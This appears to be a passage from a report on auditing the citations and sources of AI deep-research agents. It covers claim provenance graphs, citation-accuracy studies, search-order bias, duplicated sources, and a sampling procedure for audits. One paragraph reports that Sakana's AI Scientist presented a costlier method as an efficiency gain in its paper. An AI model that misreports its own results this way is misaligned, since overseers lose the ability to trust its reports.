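| Pages the agent opened | The policy appeared, but the agent opened only a comparison site |
| Pages the answer cites | The answer cites a page that the agent never opened |
| Passage behind each claim | The cited page is about trekking cover but gives no altitude limit |
| Each page's own source | The comparison site copied the limit from an old press release |

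The operator can log the first five records automatically. An outsider usually sees only the cited pages and has to read them to find the supporting passages. The last record takes research, usually by a person. An upload log, which helps with planted hubs, shows who added a document but not where its author got the facts.

### What a list of citations leaves out

A citation points the reader to a source, but not to the passage that supports the claim. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose claim-level auditability, in which every key claim links to the specific evidence for it. They argue that embedding search makes bad citations likely. A paper that supports a treatment and one that refutes it are about the same subject, so the search can return either for the same claim.

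A log of an agent's actions isn't enough to show how it reached a conclusion. One example is the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one task, it tried to reduce the computing cost of training neural networks. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more calculations and 18% more time, yet the system still presented the result in its paper as better efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but evaluators spent hours working out how the system had got from those results to that conclusion.

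Rasheed and colleagues would store the missing links as a graph with three kinds of node. A source node holds a web address, an excerpt and a timestamp. A reasoning node holds one inference and the name of the model that made it. A claim node holds a statement and its position in the answer. Each edge has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a "supports" edge also has a strength from 0 to 1. The graph yields three measures, and timing the checkers gives a fourth:

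- coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims
- soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports / all conflicts between its sources
- audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check a claim

In the paper's worked example, an answer contains three claims, and only one has a complete path, so coverage is 0.33. One of four citations supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. The answer omits both conflicts, so contradiction transparency is 0. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether real agents can build such graphs reliably.

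The design also has gaps that matter for popularity. Source nodes have no incoming edges, so the record stops at the page the agent retrieved, and two pages that copied the same press release look like separate sources. Contradiction transparency covers only conflicts among retrieved sources, so it misses a dispute if the search found only one side. And if a model writes the reasoning nodes, they may not describe what drove its choice, a problem Jinadu and colleagues found when models explained their paper recommendations.

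Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if checking its work takes far less effort than producing it. Almost no human check could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because an agent writes a report in minutes. It is more useful to compare the time spent checking with the time an expert would need to research the question without the agent.

### Comparing claims with sources

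Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured how well the sources that real systems cite support their answers. They split each answer into statements and built two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites. The factual support matrix marks which sources support each statement, as judged by a language model that reads the pages.

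Suppose the trekking answer lists sources A, B and C:

| Statement | Cites | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers treks up to 6,000 metres | A, B | B, C |
| It includes helicopter rescue | A | None |
| It costs €80 | C | C |

Two of the four citations are correct, so citation accuracy is 50%. The answer includes two of the three correct pairings of a statement with a source, so citation thoroughness is 67%. One statement in three has no support in any listed source.

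The researchers put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025, 168 about debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. The table shows the results for five deep research agents and one ordinary search mode.

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
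| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as ranging from 40% to 80%. The lower end is uncertain because the paper gives Gemini's score as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text, and GPT-5's ordinary search mode also scores below the range. Most of YouChat's citations were accurate, but three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. Citation accuracy excludes statements without citations, so one measure isn't enough. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) also makes this point about evaluations of search systems.

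Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's average answer had about 30 statements, of which about seven were relevant. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, only about one answer in six contained a supported relevant statement. Yet the average answer had about six citations, 58% of them accurate. Most of the accurate citations must have belonged to statements that the judging model labeled irrelevant, which seems unlikely.

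The judging model's decisions correlated at 0.62 with people's on 100 checks, which is only moderate agreement. The tool that downloaded the pages failed on about 15% of the addresses, often because of paywalls. If the only page that supports a statement is behind a paywall, the statement counts as unsupported. These systems are also more than a year old, so the method is now more useful to an auditor than the scores.

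Another DeepTRACE measure, source necessity, is the share of listed sources needed to support all the supportable statements. It penalises answers that pad their source lists, but also those that cite independent confirmation. If an answer cites three independent laboratories for the same result, one is enough to support the statement, and the other two count as unnecessary.

### When every citation is sound

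An answer can pass all these checks and still mislead, because the agent may never have read the evidence against its conclusion. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) studies this problem. An early document that supports a claim can lead the agent to write similar queries, open more supporting documents and stop before it finds opposing evidence.

Each question has a fixed pool of documents, each scored from −1 (opposes the claim) to 1 (supports it). The target is the average score of the whole pool. An auditor who looks only at the documents the agent read gets the average of those, which can be very different.

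Their correction, called CESS, starts from a model that predicts every document's score before the search begins. It then adjusts the average prediction using the documents the agent read:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N pₜ sₜ)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for the pool of N documents, and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For the document the agent chose in round t, Yₜ is the actual score, mₜ is the predicted score, and pₜ is the logged probability of choosing that document. The probability that the search lasted until round t is sₜ. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to reach. Because a few documents can make this estimate unstable, CESS then moves it part of the way back towards m̄.

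For example, suppose four of ten documents support a claim and six oppose it, so the pool's average is −0.2. The agent reads two supporting documents, which average 1, and stops because its limit is two. The model had predicted an average of −0.4 for the pool and 0.2 for each of these two documents, and the agent had a 40% chance of choosing each. Each document gives a correction of (1 − 0.2) / (10 × 0.4) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. Moving halfway back towards the prediction gives −0.3, still much closer to the truth than 1.

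Xiao and colleagues tested the method on a public agent, Open Deep Research, with 36 debate claims. They paired two searches for each claim, one listing supporting documents first and the other opposing documents first. They ran each pair three times, giving 108 paired comparisons, or 216 searches. The table covers the first two documents the agent chose in each search.

| Method | Average error | Change when the order reverses | Wrong direction |
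|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 | 49% |
| Prediction alone | 0.240 | 0 | 33% |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 | 31% |

"Wrong direction" means that the estimate and the pool fell into different categories (positive, neutral or negative). CESS did much better than the average of the documents read, but so did the prediction alone, which ignores the search. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model score the whole pool, and the documents the agent read added little.

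CESS did less well in other tests. On 200 questions from medical reviews, it reduced the error by only 9%. In debate searches of up to ten rounds, it reduced the error from 0.411 to 0.310 but got the direction wrong in 52% of cases, up from 42%. A simpler method, which moved the average of the documents that were read towards a typical value from other questions, had a lower error of 0.243.

CESS also needs a fixed pool of documents and a logged probability for every choice, and the open web provides neither. If the agent can't reach some of the documents, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. If it can't reach a fifth of the pool, the range is at least 0.4 wide on a scale from −1 to 1.

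The paired searches may be more useful to an auditor than the correction. Both searches in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64% of pairs, and the agent had chosen different sequences of documents in 75%. So the order of the early results changed what the agent looked for later. Xiao and colleagues prove that comparing two corrected estimates can't measure this effect, because the correction is designed to give both searches the same answer, so the auditor has to compare what the agent read in each search.

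The study ordered the documents by which side they supported, not by popularity. An auditor could use the same design to test popularity by running two searches over the same pool of documents, one listing well-known sites first and the other listing little-known sites first. If the conclusion changes, the ranking of popular sites affects the answer.

### Many citations, one origin

Auditing takes less time when an agent's citations come from a few popular publishers. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to vet a publisher and three minutes to check a citation. Auditing a hundred citations then takes about eight hours if they come from ten publishers and about 32 hours if they come from 80. The auditor still has to check every citation, so the time saved comes from vetting fewer publishers.

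Vetting the publisher can't replace those checks. Anyone can publish on many of the most cited platforms, and a reputable site can carry a press release or an outdated page. Different domains may also share an owner, and some cited pages are AI-generated.

An answer can also cite many sources that share a single origin. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that had all passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, several cited URLs traced back to the same evidence. A check limited to whether each citation supports its claim would pass all of these answers.

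News has the same problem. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many copies. They labelled 150 of the matching pairs with the help of an AI assistant:

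| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Syndicated content | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match, mostly shared page text such as login notices | 27 |

Software can do the first round of tracing, but it misses rewritten articles. The detector found 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way a newspaper might. When three language models reworded 200 articles, it found none of the rewrites. A second test, which looks for people and places that the earlier article didn't mention, recognised most of these rewrites but only 17% of real articles that shared a source. A person still has to look for agency credits, identical quotations and shared mistakes.

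To see what tracing changes, suppose the trekking answer has 12 citations to 12 different sites. Eight repeat an insurer's press release, two quote the policy, one relies on a regulator's notice and one on a climber's own claim. By site, the HHI is 12 × (1/12)² = 0.083, equivalent to 12 equal sources. By origin it is

(8/12)² + (2/12)² + (1/12)² + (1/12)² = 70/144 = 0.486

Its reciprocal is about 2.1, so the 12 citations are about as concentrated as if they were split evenly between two independent sources. The auditor should also calculate this for each important claim, because a single claim, such as the altitude limit, might rest on the press release alone.

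A low number of independent sources isn't always a problem. The insurance policy is enough to establish what it covers, and eight travel blogs add nothing to it. Independent sources do matter when the question is whether the insurer pays claims promptly.

### Models count copies as confirmation

A language model could do the grouping, but it may need explicit instructions. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when they appeared in one news report and 90% when they appeared in three identical reports from different outlets. A note that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to phi4's acceptance rate, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero. When the three reports were worded differently, the note reduced Gemini's rate only from 100% to 36%.

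A newer model made a related mistake with medical research. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a trial report on a drug, such as the migraine drug erenumab, along with either a later paper from the same trial or a report from a separate one. The model correctly identified which paper came from a separate trial ten times out of ten for each of three drug topics. But when they asked it to combine the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent support five times out of five for each topic.

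The model could recognise the connection but didn't use it. In two later topics, telling the model to group the papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none, and the model still credited the separate trial. The test covered only five topics, and the repeated calls used the same inputs, but an auditor can easily try the instruction.

Better records would make the grouping depend less on the model. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) recommends linking each text to its source and each rewrite to the material it used, so that a search system can give many versions of one account the right weight.

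### Running the search again

An overseer who didn't save the records can't recover them by asking the question again. Kirsten and colleagues ran their questions twice, about two months apart, in the summer of 2025. The two sets of pages overlapped by 18% for Google's AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary Google search.

These figures are Jaccard similarities, so the share of the first run's pages that reappear in the second is higher. If both runs return equally long lists, an overlap of 18% means that about 31% of the pages reappear. For ordinary search, about 62% reappear, so a repeat audit would still miss more than a third of the evidence.

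The topics in the answers changed much less than the pages did, so a new run might support the same general account with different sources. Specific answers were less stable. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, and repeated them after five minutes and after 24 hours. They set the models' randomness to its minimum where possible, but 9% to 28% of the answers still changed category. For example, AI Overviews said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said five minutes later that it does.

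If a repeat search finds different pages, that doesn't show that the original citations were wrong. A repeat search can't confirm them either, because a cited page may have changed since the agent read it, so the operator should save a copy of each page when the agent answers. To find out whether an update has changed an agent's sources, the auditor should also run the old version several times, since some of its sources would have changed without the update.

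### Do people check the sources?

These records are useful only if someone reads them. Evidence on whether citations make people less careful is mixed, and most of it measures trust or preference rather than whether people check the sources.

In the largest study, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users compared answers from two anonymous AI search systems and cast about 12,000 votes for the better one. They tended to prefer answers with more citations. In an analysis of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). The study is correlational, though, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

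Users didn't consistently prefer answers that cited well-known sources. They were slightly less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia, and slightly more likely to prefer those that cited social media or community blogs. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

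Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people using Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources as the assistant, so their checks may not have been independent.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which source citations were associated with less over-reliance on wrong answers. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people tended to rate incorrect claims about data as less accurate when citations linked them to the steps of the analysis.

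Part of the disagreement may come from how easy the evidence is to reach. Earlier research summarised in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people often ignore links to other sites but engage more with evidence shown beside the answer. Readers can quickly check an answer against a visible passage, but a row of site names may only make the answer look well researched.

Researchers are closer to overseers, since they have to answer for what they publish. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who use AI for academic writing. The interviewees described constant checking, but also said that an author's reputation or a prestigious journal helped them judge a paper's relevance. None of these studies measured professional overseers, and none varied how well known a source was to see whether people checked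 well-known sources less.

An organisation can test whether well-known names affect how often its reviewers catch wrong citations. It can mix claims with deliberately wrong citations into their normal work, attribute half to well-known names and half to unfamiliar ones, and compare how many of each they catch.

### An audit procedure

1. Save the first five records when the agent answers, with a dated copy of every page it opened.
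2. Pick answers at random, then pick one claim from each. Include claims without citations.
3. Give the checker the claim and the text of the cited page, with the site's name hidden. Record whether a passage supports the claim and how long the check took.
4. Trace the supporting pages to their origins and calculate the effective number of independent sources.
5. Look for contrary evidence among the results the agent didn't open, then run a new search worded to find the opposite answer.
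6. Repeat some of the questions several times to see how much the sources and answers change by chance.

The number of claims to check depends on how precise the result has to be. For a share p of supported claims in a random sample of n, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Claims checked | Margin if 50% are supported | Margin if 90% are supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
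| 400 | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

With a hundred claims, the margin of error is therefore up to about 10 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish an agent with 60% of its claims supported from one with 90%, but not to detect a small improvement. If the checker finds no unsupported claims among the hundred, the true rate of unsupported claims could still be as high as about 3%.

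These margins assume independent claims, so the procedure takes only one from each answer. Claims in the same answer often share a source and fail together. With ten claims from each of ten answers and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the margin grows from 9.8 to about 16 points.

Comparing popular sources with less popular ones takes a larger sample. If 50 of the 100 claims cite well-known sites and 50 cite little-known ones, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups can reach 20 percentage points. Using 400 claims in each group, as in the test of download counts, would reduce it to about 7.
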